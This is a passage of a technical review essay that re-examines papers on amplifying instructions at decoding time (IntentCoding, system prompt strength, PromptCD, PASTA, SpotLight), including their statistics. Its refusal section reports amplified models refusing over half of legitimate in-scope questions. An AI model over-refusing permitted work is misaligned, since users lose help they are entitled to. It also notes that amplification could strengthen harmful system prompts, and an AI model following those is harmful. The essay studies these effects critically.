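Fang and colleagues used only the English Python problems (apparently 105) and reported only the score for following the rules. A program that obeys every rule but computes the wrong answer therefore counts as a success. Amplifying only the style rules could plausibly reduce correctness, and the paper has no figures on that.

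*CIFE* (2025), which introduces a competing set of 1,000 Python tasks, criticizes IFEvalCode and similar benchmarks for problems such as small size and narrow or synthetic constraints. CodeConstraints is more open to that criticism than IFEvalCode because a script generated it and it covers only four kinds of constraint.

IFEvalCode was still hard for much newer models in February 2026. On 25 Python problems, Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed the rules in 64% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in 44%, according to the *IFEvalCode* page of Inspect Evals, a public collection of model tests. With so few problems, each figure has a standard error of about 10 points.

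### Ten wins out of twelve

The table shows the main results in percent, with the highest score in each row in bold. Beam search and IntentCoding both kept four partial programs. For nucleus sampling, the table gives the best score from three values of *p* (0.7, 0.8 and 0.9), with each score averaged over three runs. AdapT is a form of sampling that raises the temperature at difficult points, such as the start of a block of code, and lowers it elsewhere.

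| Model and test | Greedy | Beam search | Nucleus | AdapT | Selective Prompt Anchoring | IntentCoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CodeLlama** | | | | | | |
| CodeConstraints | 31.0 | 18.0 | 35.7 | 31.3 | 44.0 | **53.0** |
| IFEvalCode | 19.0 | 15.2 | 18.7 | 18.9 | 21.9 | **24.8** |
| HumanEval | 31.1 | 34.2 | 31.5 | 34.2 | 37.2 | **40.2** |
| LiveCodeBench | 6.8 | 6.6 | 7.4 | 7.5 | 6.3 | **8.4** |
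| **DeepSeek-Coder** | | | | | | |
| CodeConstraints | 23.0 | 28.0 | 21.0 | 20.3 | 29.0 | **39.0** |
| IFEvalCode | 17.1 | 23.8 | 17.1 | 17.0 | 24.8 | **28.6** |
| HumanEval | 48.2 | 51.8 | 46.7 | 45.3 | 53.7 | **59.8** |
| LiveCodeBench | 14.9 | 16.4 | 14.5 | 14.8 | 15.6 | **17.8** |
| **Qwen2.5-Coder** | | | | | | |
| CodeConstraints | 46.0 | 35.0 | 47.0 | 43.3 | **69.0** | 65.0 |
| IFEvalCode | 23.8 | 27.6 | 26.0 | 26.7 | 28.6 | **33.3** |
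| HumanEval | 60.4 | **70.1** | 59.2 | 60.6 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 25.1 | 27.7 | 24.2 | 24.9 | 24.2 | **28.5** |

Fang and colleagues write that IntentCoding "consistently and significantly outperforms all baseline decoding strategies across all LLMs and benchmarks". Their results include two exceptions, both with Qwen2.5-Coder. Beam search scored 70.1% on HumanEval, compared with 65.2% for IntentCoding, and Selective Prompt Anchoring scored 69% on CodeConstraints, compared with 65% for IntentCoding.

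The abstract of *IntentCoding* reports relative improvements, which look larger than differences in percentage points. The 71.0% improvement on CodeConstraints is CodeLlama's rise from 31 to 53 problems solved out of 100. The 29.3% improvement on HumanEval is a rise of 9.1 percentage points, or 15 more problems solved out of 164.

The gains on IFEvalCode also depend on the baseline scores. Yang and colleagues tested models of the same families and sizes and got 22.9% for CodeLlama, 21.9% for DeepSeek-Coder and 27.6% for Qwen2.5-Coder, all higher than the greedy scores above. They may have tested versions trained to follow instructions. Measured against their scores, IntentCoding gains between 2 and 7 points, rather than between 6 and 12.

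Fang and colleagues searched for the best anchoring strength for the Selective Prompt Anchoring baseline, which should favor it. Yet it scored below greedy decoding on LiveCodeBench for CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder. If they had searched separately on each benchmark and included ω = 1 (no anchoring), it could not have scored below greedy decoding, so they probably either left out that value or chose one strength for several benchmarks.

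Nucleus sampling ran at a fixed temperature of 0.2, which makes it close to greedy decoding. In the earlier example about the sea, this temperature would raise the probability of "The" from 0.574 to 0.924. "The" would then be the only token in the nucleus at all three values of *p*, so the method would always pick it. A low temperature is a reasonable choice when each problem gets one attempt, but the experiment doesn't show how IntentCoding compares with nucleus sampling at the higher temperatures common in chat systems.

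### What the average column measures

Fang and colleagues also report an average for each method. Recalculating it from the individual scores shows that they weighted each benchmark by its number of problems. LiveCodeBench has 880 of the roughly 1,249 problems, so it gets 70% of the weight, while CodeConstraints gets only 8%.

| Model | Average | Greedy | Beam search | Selective Prompt Anchoring | IntentCoding |
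|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | Weighted, as printed | 13.0 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 17.5 |
| CodeLlama | Equal weights | 22.0 | 18.5 | 27.4 | 31.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | Weighted, as printed | 20.1 | 22.6 | 22.4 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | Equal weights | 25.8 | 30.0 | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | Weighted, as printed | 31.3 | 33.8 | 33.4 | 36.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | Equal weights | 38.8 | 40.1 | 46.5 | 48.0 |

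The weighting makes IntentCoding's gains look smaller because IntentCoding gains the fewest points on LiveCodeBench. It also makes Selective Prompt Anchoring, an older method, look further behind IntentCoding on Qwen2.5-Coder. With equal weights, the gap there is only 1.5 points, and Selective Prompt Anchoring is well ahead of beam search.

### How large a difference has to be

Another set of 100 problems of the same kind would give somewhat different scores. The standard error estimates the typical size of this variation. For a success rate *p* on *N* problems it is

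$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

CodeLlama's scores of 31% and 53% on CodeConstraints, each measured on 100 problems, have standard errors of 4.6 and 5.0 points. The standard error of their difference is √(4.6² + 5.0²), or 6.8 points. If the two methods were equally good, a difference of more than about 13 points (1.96 standard errors) would occur less than 5% of the time. CodeLlama's gain of 22 points is well above that.

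This calculation treats the two scores as if they came from different problems, but both methods answered the same ones, so an unusually hard set would lower both scores. A paired test takes this into account and can detect smaller differences, but it requires knowing which problems each method solved, and Fang and colleagues report only totals.

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found that, across more than 100,000 pairs of models, the standard error of a paired difference was usually about as large as that of a single score. For success rates near 50%, using this estimate for a paired comparison lowers the required difference from 11 points to 8 on HumanEval, and from 14 to 10 on a test with 100 problems.

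The next table applies both tests to the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. It counts how many of IntentCoding's leads are too large to be likely by chance:

| IntentCoding compared with | Higher score | Passes the unpaired test | Passes the estimated paired test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 12 of 12 | 5 | 9 |
| Beam search | 11 of 12 | 2 | 5 |
| Nucleus sampling, best *p* | 12 of 12 | 6 | 8 |
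| Selective Prompt Anchoring | 11 of 12 | 1 | 3 |

On CodeConstraints, IntentCoding's leads over greedy decoding and nucleus sampling pass the stricter unpaired test for all three models. Its leads over beam search also pass that test easily with CodeLlama (35 points) and Qwen2.5-Coder (30 points), but its 11-point lead with DeepSeek-Coder passes only the paired test.

The comparison with Selective Prompt Anchoring is much less certain. On CodeConstraints, IntentCoding scores 9 and 10 points higher in two comparisons and 4 points lower in a third. Even with the paired test, only the 10-point lead is statistically significant. Neither of IntentCoding's two losses is large enough to rule out chance.

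IntentCoding beat greedy decoding in all 12 results, and together these wins are stronger evidence than most of the single results. If the two methods were equally good and the results were independent, IntentCoding would win all 12 about once in 4,096 tries. The results aren't fully independent, because the same three models appear throughout, but luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

Fang and colleagues report a margin for the sampling methods, such as 35.7 ± 1.2 for CodeLlama on CodeConstraints. This margin covers the variation between three runs on the same problems but not the variation from the choice of problems, which Wang considers essential for judging a model's general ability. The standard error for that score is 4.8 points, four times the reported margin.

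*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing standard errors and paired differences with every comparison, and gives formulas for questions that come in related groups. The CodeConstraints problems are all variations on the same short request, so the calculation above describes how results might vary on more problems from the same script. Results on other kinds of programming constraint could differ by much more.

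### Amplification without the wider search

IntentCoding changes two things compared with greedy decoding: it amplifies the instruction, and it keeps four partial programs instead of one. Fang and colleagues separated the two on CodeConstraints by also running it with a beam width of 1. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-Coder:

| | Width 1 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No amplification | 46% (greedy decoding) | 35% (beam search) |
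| Amplification | 63% | 65% |

Amplification alone accounts for 17 of the 19 points that IntentCoding gains over greedy decoding. Keeping four partial programs instead of one raises the score by 2 points with amplification and lowers it by 11 without. IntentCoding also beat greedy decoding for the other two models when it kept only one partial program, so on this benchmark the gain doesn't come mainly from the wider search.

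Fang and colleagues report this test only for CodeConstraints, where ordinary beam search lowers the scores of two of the three models. On the other three benchmarks, beam search beats greedy decoding in seven of nine cases. For Qwen2.5-Coder, it gains 2.6 points on LiveCodeBench, compared with 3.4 for IntentCoding, and 9.7 points on HumanEval, twice as much as IntentCoding. Much of IntentCoding's improvement on these benchmarks could therefore come from the search.

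A second ablation, again on CodeConstraints, compared the ensemble of six strengths with single fixed strengths. A poorly chosen single strength could greatly reduce accuracy. IntentCoding at width 4 beat the best single strength for every model. At width 1, which separates the ensemble's effect from the search's, it beat the single strengths in "almost all cases".

This fits poorly with the main results. Selective Prompt Anchoring also uses a single strength, but it scored 69% with Qwen2.5-Coder, more than the ensemble at either width. One possible reason is that the two methods mask the text differently and so may amplify somewhat different signals. Their searches may also have covered different strengths. CodeLlama did best at α = 1.0, the highest value in IntentCoding's list, so an even stronger setting might have worked better.

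Even so, a developer with no test problems to tune on can use the same six strengths for every model and, on this evidence, do about as well as with a single tuned strength.

### Fast per token, and sometimes shorter

Fang and colleagues timed the methods on CodeConstraints with one A100, a data-center graphics processor (GPU) made by Nvidia. Greedy decoding took about 45 milliseconds per token, IntentCoding at width 1 about 49, beam search at width 4 about 50, and IntentCoding at width 4 about 51. The next table shows the average time per problem, with the average number of tokens in brackets:

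| Model | Greedy | IntentCoding, width 1 | Beam search, width 4 | IntentCoding, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 7.8 s (172) | 10.5 s (212) | 12.7 s (254) | 10.8 s (210) |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 8.7 s (193) | 10.1 s (206) | 12.7 s (255) | 12.1 s (236) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 8.6 s (186) | 5.1 s (104) | 12.4 s (254) | 7.4 s (146) |

IntentCoding at width 1 processes two texts at each step instead of one, but takes only 7% to 9% longer per token than greedy decoding. A GPU working on a single short text leaves most of its capacity unused, so adding a few texts to the batch takes little extra time. A busy server that already fills its batches with other users' requests has no such spare capacity, so its time per token would come much closer to doubling.

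At the same width, IntentCoding takes 2% to 4% longer per token than beam search but less time per problem, because it writes fewer tokens. Fang and colleagues capped programs at 256 tokens, and beam search nearly always reached that limit because, they explain, it tends to add code unrelated to the request, like the testing code after the function for the set of 99 integers. If the software divides each text's total score by its length, as many programs do, that would encourage such additions, because highly predictable extra lines can improve a text's ranking.

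The saving therefore depends on the rule for stopping generation. Stopping every method at the end of the requested function would remove much of the difference. A higher length limit could increase the difference, since beam search might generate more text.

With CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder, IntentCoding at width 4 took about 40% longer per problem than greedy decoding. With Qwen2.5-Coder, it was 14% faster because it generated shorter programs.

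Reaching the token limit doesn't fully explain why beam search scored so badly on CodeConstraints. DeepSeek-Coder's beam search output was the longest of all, yet the model scored higher with beam search (28%) than with greedy decoding (23%).

### Larger and instruction-tuned models

Fang and colleagues repeated the CodeConstraints test on seven models of other sizes. They compared IntentCoding with the best score from greedy decoding or beam search, after trying widths from 1 to 4:

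| Model | Parameters | Best standard method | IntentCoding | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 13B | 31 | 39 | 8 |
| CodeLlama | 34B | 35 | 46 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 33B | 40 | 41 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 1.5B | 11 | 17 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 3B | 19 | 34 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 14B | 48 | 63 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 32B | 49 | 66 | 17 |

The gains for the three larger Qwen models in the table pass the unpaired test. CodeLlama 34B's gain passes only the estimated paired test, and the other three models' gains pass neither. DeepSeek-Coder 33B's gain is one problem out of 100, so it doesn't support the paper's claim that the method works consistently at every size.

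Without amplification, larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones. Qwen2.5-Coder scored 46% at 7 billion parameters with greedy decoding and 49% at 32 billion with the best standard method. With IntentCoding, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 65%. This suggests that the larger base models, like the smaller ones, can write such functions but give the request too little weight.

Further training addresses the same problem. Fang and colleagues also tested the instruction-tuned versions of the three original models, which their makers had trained to follow requests:

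| Instruction-tuned model | Best standard method | IntentCoding |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, 7B | 31 | 53 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7B | 52 | 69 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | 56 | 63 |

For DeepSeek-Coder, instruction tuning helped more than IntentCoding. The tuned model scored 52% without IntentCoding, while the base model scored 39% with it. Using both gave 69%, so the two can complement each other. The tuned Qwen2.5-Coder gained 7 points from IntentCoding, which is within the range of chance, and ended up slightly below the base model with IntentCoding. The tuned CodeLlama's scores are identical to the base model's, which could be a coincidence, but a copying error seems at least as likely. Without that row, only DeepSeek-Coder's gain is clearly larger than chance.

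All these models date from 2023 and 2024, and the largest has 34 billion parameters. The strongest open models of late 2026 are far better at both programming and following instructions, so they may gain much less from IntentCoding. They can probably satisfy four simple constraints easily, so a useful test would need harder combinations of rules.

*IntentCoding* first appeared as a preprint in January 2026. As of early December 2026, no other group seems to have published a replication, so all the evidence for the method comes from the team that designed it. That team also built the benchmark on which the method shows its largest gains.

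## System prompt strength: amplifying a role or rule against the default assistant

IntentCoding compares the full prompt with a copy that hides the instruction. Hiding a chatbot's system prompt still leaves the habits that developers trained into the model, such as being helpful, articulate and correct. These habits can outweigh a system prompt that conflicts with them. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model told to play a six-year-old child. When a user asks for the melting point of iron, the model answers that it is 1,538 degrees Celsius.

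The method measures how far a system prompt moves the model away from ordinary assistant behavior, then enlarges that difference by a multiplier called system prompt strength.

### Comparing a role with the default

At each step, one run of the model has the custom system prompt and the other has a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". The new logits are

$$z_{\text{new}} = z_{\text{custom}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{custom}} - z_{\text{default}})$$

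System prompt strength is classifier-free guidance with a default system prompt as the reduced prompt. Sanchez and colleagues had already used this setup in their human study. Dong and colleagues add tests on a wider range of tasks, including roles that conflict with being a good assistant.

The subtraction cancels whatever the two runs have in common. When a formatting rule is added to an ordinary assistant prompt, the remaining difference mostly reflects the rule. A role such as the six-year-old leaves a larger difference, which lowers the score of every token that is more likely under the ordinary assistant prompt than under the role.

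In a second version, a negative prompt replaces the default and describes the behavior to avoid:

$$z_{\text{new}} = z_{\text{positive}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{positive}} - z_{\text{negative}})$$

For a chatbot that should answer questions only in its own field, the negative prompt describes an overly helpful assistant that answers everything regardless of its role.

Dong and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned models: three sizes of Qwen-2.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3.1 32B. They used greedy decoding, so temperature can't explain the results.

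### Formatting rules on IFEval

For IFEval, Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o split each prompt in two. The constraints, such as a ban on commas, went into the system prompt, and the task itself went into the user's message. The table shows the percentage of constraints met under strict checking:

| Model | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | Change at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 63.8 | 65.0 | 60.3 | +1.2 |
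| Qwen-2.5-14B | 66.9 | 68.0 | 61.0 | +1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 68.3 | 70.4 | 65.6 | +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8 | 80.3 | 76.7 | +8.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 78.9 | 81.5 | 73.9 | +2.5 |
| Average | 70.0 | 73.0 | 67.5 | +3.1 |

Dong and colleagues report an average gain of 5.2 points at α = 1, but the scores in their main table give an average of 3.1. Without Llama, the average gain is 1.7. They also write that models with lower starting scores benefit most, yet the two models that started lowest gained the least, and Llama started with the second-highest score. At α = 2, every model except Llama scored lower than it did without amplification.

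Only Llama's gain is too large to be likely by chance, according to the tests applied earlier to IntentCoding. Olmo's is especially uncertain. All its IFEval scores are multiples of 1/318, which suggests that Dong and colleagues tested it on only 318 of IFEval's 834 constraints. If so, its gain is just eight constraints. Still, all five models improved at α = 1, which is some evidence of a small general benefit.

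*DIAL* (2026), which introduces a small add-on network that imitates guidance, also tests guidance itself on six models and reports gains of similar size. Its reduced prompt was the user's request without the constraints. On average, the models met every constraint in 70.1% of prompts at α = 0, 74.3% at α = 0.5 and 74.1% at α = 1 (*DIAL* writes these strengths as 1, 1.5 and 2). At α = 1, Ministral-8B gained 12.6 points, while LFM2.5-1.2B, which had the highest score at α = 0, lost 2.6.

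Llama 3.1 8B gained only 0.7 points at α = 1 in that test, while Dong and colleagues found a gain of 8.5 points. This is probably because *DIAL* puts the constraints in the user's message. In Mu and colleagues' test, doing that without guidance helped this model about as much as guidance did.

When *SyRuP* (Kim, Kang and Kim, 2026) put the constraints in the system prompt, Llama 3.1 8B met all of them in 65.3% of prompts. Contrasting runs with and without the system prompt raised this to 69.2%. Both scores are lower than the 73.6% that *DIAL* reports for ordinary prompting, with the constraints in the user's message and no amplification. The wording of the prompts also differed between the two papers, so placement may not explain the whole gap.

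To rule out an effect of splitting the prompts, Dong and colleagues report that the original IFEval prompts and the split ones score almost the same at α = 0. But Llama's two sets of scores match to the hundredth of a point under both strict and loose checking. In a later experiment with several wordings of the system prompt, the scores for ordinary prompting also change with each wording, which could not happen with the original prompts. The comparison probably used the split prompts both times, in which case it doesn't test the effect of splitting them.

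### Playing a weak student or a child

The gains are larger when the system prompt asks for something that training discourages. In one test, the model has to solve school mathematics problems while playing a student who is either good or bad at the subject. These are the percentages of problems solved:

| Model | Weak student, α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | Strong student, α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
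| Qwen-2.5-7B | 88.0 | 46.5 | 30.0 | 91.0 | 89.5 | 83.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 91.0 | 31.5 | 11.0 | 92.5 | 90.0 | 75.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 94.5 | 44.5 | 21.5 | 95.0 | 96.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 83.5 | 75.5 | 65.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 19.0 | 13.0 | 10.5 | 89.0 | 88.0 | 81.5 |

Without amplification, the Qwen models solved nearly as many problems in the weak student role as in the strong one. At α = 1, all three failed more than half the problems in the weak role, but scored about the same as before in the strong role. At α = 2, scores in the strong role also fell in every model, by 7.5 to 18 points, so part of the decline in the weak role at that strength is probably a general loss of ability.

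The score counts only final answers, and a lower score is better for the weak-student role. A real weak student would solve the easy problems and make typical mistakes on the rest. The score doesn't show whether a model that fails 89% of the problems behaves this way.

In the second test, models write essays as personas aged 6, 12, 18 and 25, and each essay's reading level is compared with a target. The Flesch–Kincaid formula estimates this level as a US school grade, based on sentence and word length. For Qwen-2.5-14B, the average distance from the target across personas fell from 3.4 grades to 1.8 at α = 2. Dong and colleagues describe this as a reduction of nearly 50%, but the other four models improved by only 10% to 25%.

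The essays written as a six-year-old remained too difficult. Their target was grade 2, but with the simpler of the two prompts for that age, amplification lowered Qwen-2.5-14B's level only from 8.2 to 6.6. Amplification also simplified text that was already at the right level. With one of the prompts for an 18-year-old, Qwen-2.5-7B wrote almost exactly at the target of grade 12 without amplification, but at grade 8.7 with α = 1. With that prompt, amplification left all five models 1.6 to 3.3 grades below the target. The signal seems to push text away from educated prose, whatever the age in the prompt.

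In a third test, the system prompt contains statements describing a persona, and a score from 0 to 1 measures how far these statements shift the model's answers about personality, politics, ethics and risk. Amplifying one statement at α = 2 raised Qwen-2.5-7B's score from 0.60 to 0.73, while five statements without amplification scored 0.85. In every model, five unamplified statements had more effect than one amplified statement.

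### Why these roles need more strength

Dong and colleagues found that α between 0.5 and 1 worked best for formatting rules, and between 1 and 2 for behavior that conflicts with training. One explanation is that a token becomes more likely than another only once α exceeds the other token's lead divided by the difference between the two tokens' instruction signals.

Little in a model's training opposes a ban on commas, so the comma's lead will often be small. If the lead is 0.5 and the signals differ by 1, the ban takes effect above α = 0.5. Training favors correct arithmetic much more strongly. If the right digit leads a wrong one by 3 and the signals differ by 2, a model playing a weak student gives the wrong digit only above α = 1.5. Using that strength for the comma ban would not strengthen the ban, but it would change other choices, some of which were already right.

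The way these tests are scored also favors high strengths. The weak student's score rises with every wrong answer, and the persona score rises with every further shift, so neither can show when the model overdoes the role. On IFEval, by contrast, a change that breaks a constraint lowers the score.

Kim, Kang and Kim's results suggest that conflict with training isn't the only factor in how strong the contrast should be. Their system prompts describe preferences about style, background knowledge, detail and safety, most of which suit a helpful assistant. Yet contrasting them with a neutral system prompt worked best at α = 2, with slightly lower scores at 3. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the contrast alone raised a judging model's average rating from 3.25 to 3.68 out of 5. Qwen2.5-1.5B is small and may respond too weakly to any system prompt. The method also chose only among the model's ten most probable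 tokens at each step, which makes a high strength safer.

### Refusing the wrong questions

OffTopicEval tests chatbots that should answer questions in one field, such as medicine, and refuse all others. Dong and colleagues used 50 questions inside and 50 outside each of 21 fields, plus off-topic questions designed to trick the model into answering. They write that acceptance of legitimate questions "remains stable or even increases" as α rises. In their main table, it falls in all five models at each step. These are the percentages for Llama 3.1 8B under both versions of the method:

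| Comparison prompt and strength | Legitimate questions accepted | Off-topic questions refused | Trick questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No amplification | 98.9 | 17.9 | 1.4 |
| Default, α = 1 | 72.5 | 60.6 | 15.4 |
| Default, α = 2 | 43.9 | 80.7 | 30.4 |
| Negative, α = 1 | 98.2 | 44.1 | 3.1 |
| Negative, α = 2 | 97.1 | 55.3 | 3.5 |
| Negative, α = 3 | 96.2 | 62.8 | 4.8 |

With the default prompt as the comparison, Llama at α = 2 refused more than half of the questions it was supposed to answer. To see how this can happen, suppose a medical chatbot has a 10% chance of refusing a legitimate question, while the default assistant has a 1% chance. The odds of refusal are then 1 to 9 and 1 to 99, a ratio of 11. If refusing and answering are the only options, each unit of α multiplies the chatbot's odds of refusal by 11. Its chance of refusing rises to 55% at α = 1 and 93% at α = 2.

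The negative prompt mostly fixes this. At α = 2, Llama accepted 97.1% of legitimate questions, and in the other four models acceptance rose above its unamplified level. Those four models must have been at least as likely to refuse legitimate questions under the negative prompt as under the role prompt, so the subtraction no longer favored refusal. In the medical chatbot example, if the chance of refusal under the comparison prompt were 5% instead of 1%, the odds of refusal would grow only 2.1-fold per unit of α, and the chatbot would still answer at α = 2.

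The price is weaker refusal. At α = 2, Llama refused 55.3% of off-topic questions with the negative prompt, compared with 80.7% with the default. On trick questions, its refusals fell from 30.4% to 3.5%. Averaged over the five models at the same strength, the two versions compare as follows:

| Average of five models | No amplification | Default, α = 2 | Negative, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate questions accepted | 82% | 56% | 91% |
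| Off-topic questions refused | 44% | 76% | 55% |
| Trick questions refused | 22% | 47% | 18% |

In Dong and colleagues' results, four of the five models refused fewer trick questions with the negative prompt than without any amplification. The exception was Llama, which refused 1.4% of them without amplification. These results contradict the paper's claim that the benefit of the negative prompt is particularly evident on trick questions.

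The combined score used to rank the settings is the harmonic mean of acceptance and average refusal. For Llama, the default version at α = 2 scores 49.0 and the negative version at α = 3 scores 50.1. The first setting refuses most legitimate questions and the second answers 95% of the trick questions, so the choice depends on which mistake is worse. The 45-point gain in refusal reported in the abstract matches the negative version at α = 3, which raised Llama's refusal of ordinary off-topic questions from 17.9% to 62.8%.

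### Five wordings of the same rules

Dong and colleagues also wrote the IFEval system prompts in five ways, including plain sentences, numbered lists and rules with words in capitals, and tested them on Qwen-2.5-7B. These are the strict scores:

| Wording | α = 0 | α = 1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| V0 | 63.8 | 65.0 | 1.2 |
| V1 | 57.0 | 68.6 | 11.6 |
| V2 | 57.7 | 65.7 | 8.0 |
| V3 | 62.5 | 66.9 | 4.4 |
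| V4 | 62.5 | 67.0 | 4.6 |

The paper describes the gains as consistent, ranging from 5.4 to 7.2 points and averaging 6.1. The table gives a similar average, 6.0, but a range of 1.2 to 11.6. Amplification roughly halved the gap between the best and worst wordings, from 6.8 points to 3.6, so a poor wording does less harm.

Amplification also changed the ranking of the wordings. V0 fell from first to last, and V1 rose from last to first. The best wording with amplification beat the best wording without it by 4.8 points. The main experiment used V0 for this model, so its 1.2-point gain probably understates what amplification can do.

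Dong and colleagues recommend starting with α between 0.5 and 1 and raising it only if the model still fails to follow the prompt. *DIAL*'s results support the lower end of that range for formatting rules, since α = 0.5 did as well on average as α = 1. For roles, a developer also needs to check ordinary requests at each strength, because Llama lost a quarter of its legitimate answers by α = 1. A developer could avoid choosing a single value by pooling several strengths, as IntentCoding does, but the highest strength it uses is 1, which is below the best setting for some of these roles.

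### PromptCD: opposite instructions and a safeguard

Bi, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *PromptCD*, also contrast a positive prompt with a negative one. To make a model rely on a supplied text, for example, the positive prompt tells it to answer from the text and the negative prompt tells it to answer from its own knowledge. They score each token by

$$\log P_{\text{positive}}(v) - \gamma \log P_{\text{negative}}(v)$$

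Here γ is the weight on the negative run, not 1 + α. As with ε in Instructive Decoding, it converts to α = γ/(1 − γ), so the standard setting of γ = 0.5 corresponds to α = 1. Bi and colleagues also tried 0.2 and 0.8, which correspond to α = 0.25 and α = 4. On Llama 2 7B, 0.5 gave the best results for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, though the tested values are too far apart to locate the best setting.

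One of their examples includes the logits for a choice that prompting alone almost changed. In the supplied text, the official language of France was English, and the model was supposed to accept this when answering a question about a Frenchman's country. Without the text and the positive prompt, "French" had a logit of 19.27 and "English" 12.21. With them, "French" fell to 17.58 and "English" rose to 17.06. This cut the lead of "French" from 7.06 to 0.52, but greedy decoding still picked it. If the run without the text served as the comparison, any α above 0.08 would reverse the choice.

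The full results suggest that the positive prompt often accounts for most of PromptCD's improvement. Bi and colleagues tested four models on three collections of questions in which a supplied text contradicts what the model learned in training. On average over the 12 combinations, PromptCD made the models give the text's answer 22.8 percentage points more often than with no special prompt. The gain over the better of two ordinary prompts for the same purpose was 3.1 points, and PromptCD did slightly worse in two combinations. However, it more reliably reduced answers from the model's own knowledge.

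On attacks meant to elicit harmful text, PromptCD raised the share of safe responses from 17.6% to 76.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 9.9% to 38.7% for Mistral-7B. The published comparison omits the positive safety prompt without the contrast, so it doesn't show how much the amplification added. Dong et al. and Kim et al. both warn that amplification could also make a model follow harmful system prompts more closely.

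Bi and colleagues use a plausibility threshold, which Dong and colleagues do not describe. It rejects any token whose probability under the positive prompt is below a set fraction of the top token's. To test it, Bi and colleagues measured how often an output contained either the text's answer or the one the model had learned, since an output with neither is probably irrelevant or nonsense. This rate stayed within 2 percentage points of ordinary decoding in all four models with the threshold, but without it fell from 77.8% to 30.7% for Llama 2 7B and from 89.8% to 62.4% for Qwen2.5-7B.

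## Dynamic rejection: strengthening attention to the instruction and undoing it when it goes too far

The methods described so far adjust the logits after the model computes them. Another group acts earlier, inside the network, by increasing the model's attention to the instruction's tokens. This can improve compliance, but it can also make the model neglect the user's question. DIRECTER, a method from March 2026, compares each choice made with strengthened attention to the model's ordinary choice, and weakens or undoes the intervention when the strengthened choice looks implausible.

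### Queries, keys and values

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer contains several attention heads that work side by side. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each. Every head has two lists of numbers for each token in the text, a key and a value. For the token it is currently processing, it also computes a third list, the query. The head compares the query *q* with the key *k* of each token and turns the results into attention weights with a softmax:

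$$a_i = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_j e^{\,q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

Here *d* is the length of the lists, and the output is the sum of the values *v*, each multiplied by its token's weight. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows, so the program stores them in a cache and reuses them.

PASTA and SpotLight change the attention weights, DIRECTER changes the keys, and V-Steer changes the values. An attention head's weights add up to 1, so with PASTA, SpotLight and DIRECTER, any attention the instruction gains comes from the rest of the text.

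### PASTA and SpotLight

*Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced **PASTA**, which steers only selected attention heads. It multiplies those heads' attention to everything outside the instruction by 0.01, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. An instruction that had 10% of a head's attention ends up with 0.10/(0.10 + 0.009), or 92%. To choose the heads, the researchers steered each one separately on 1,000 examples from each of several tasks and kept those that ranked near the top on every task. In one test, a model had to give a person's occupation in JSON after reading their biography. PASTA raised the share of valid JSON from 60.0% to 96.6% for LLaMA 7B, and the share of answers that also gave the right occupation from 54.9% to 85.1%. Steering all the heads at once did worse than not steering.

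**SpotLight**, from *Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025), works on every head but intervenes only where the instruction's share of attention is below a target. There, it multiplies the exponential of each instruction token in the softmax by the target share divided by the current share. With a target of 10% and a current share of 2%, the factor is 5, and the new share is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.98), or 9.3%. On IFEval, SpotLight raised the share of prompts with every constraint met from 43% to 51% on average over seven models. Venkateswaran and Contractor describe this as a relative improvement of 26%, but their table gives an average of 18%, and 26% matches only the model that gained most, Qwen2.5 3B.

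### Oversteering

Oversteering means amplifying an instruction so much that correctness or text quality falls. PASTA's experiments include an early example. Steering GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, raised the share of its answers that were valid JSON from 28.8% to 91.5%, but lowered the share with the right occupation from 25.1% to 18.6%. Putting three worked examples in the prompt instead gave 84.2% valid JSON and 72.7% correct answers.

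The damage depended on how the instruction was worded. With PASTA and a rephrased instruction, 77.5% of GPT-J's outputs were valid JSON and 68.1% of its answers were correct. Zhang and colleagues also varied how many attention heads they steered in LLaMA 7B. Steering more heads made the model follow the format more closely, but beyond a certain number its answers became less accurate and less fluent.

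Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, offer a mathematical explanation. In their simplified model, *m* rules from the instruction compete with *k* rules from the rest of the text. Adding a constant *B* to the instruction's attention scores leaves the other rules with a combined weight of

$$\frac{k}{m\,e^{B} + k}$$

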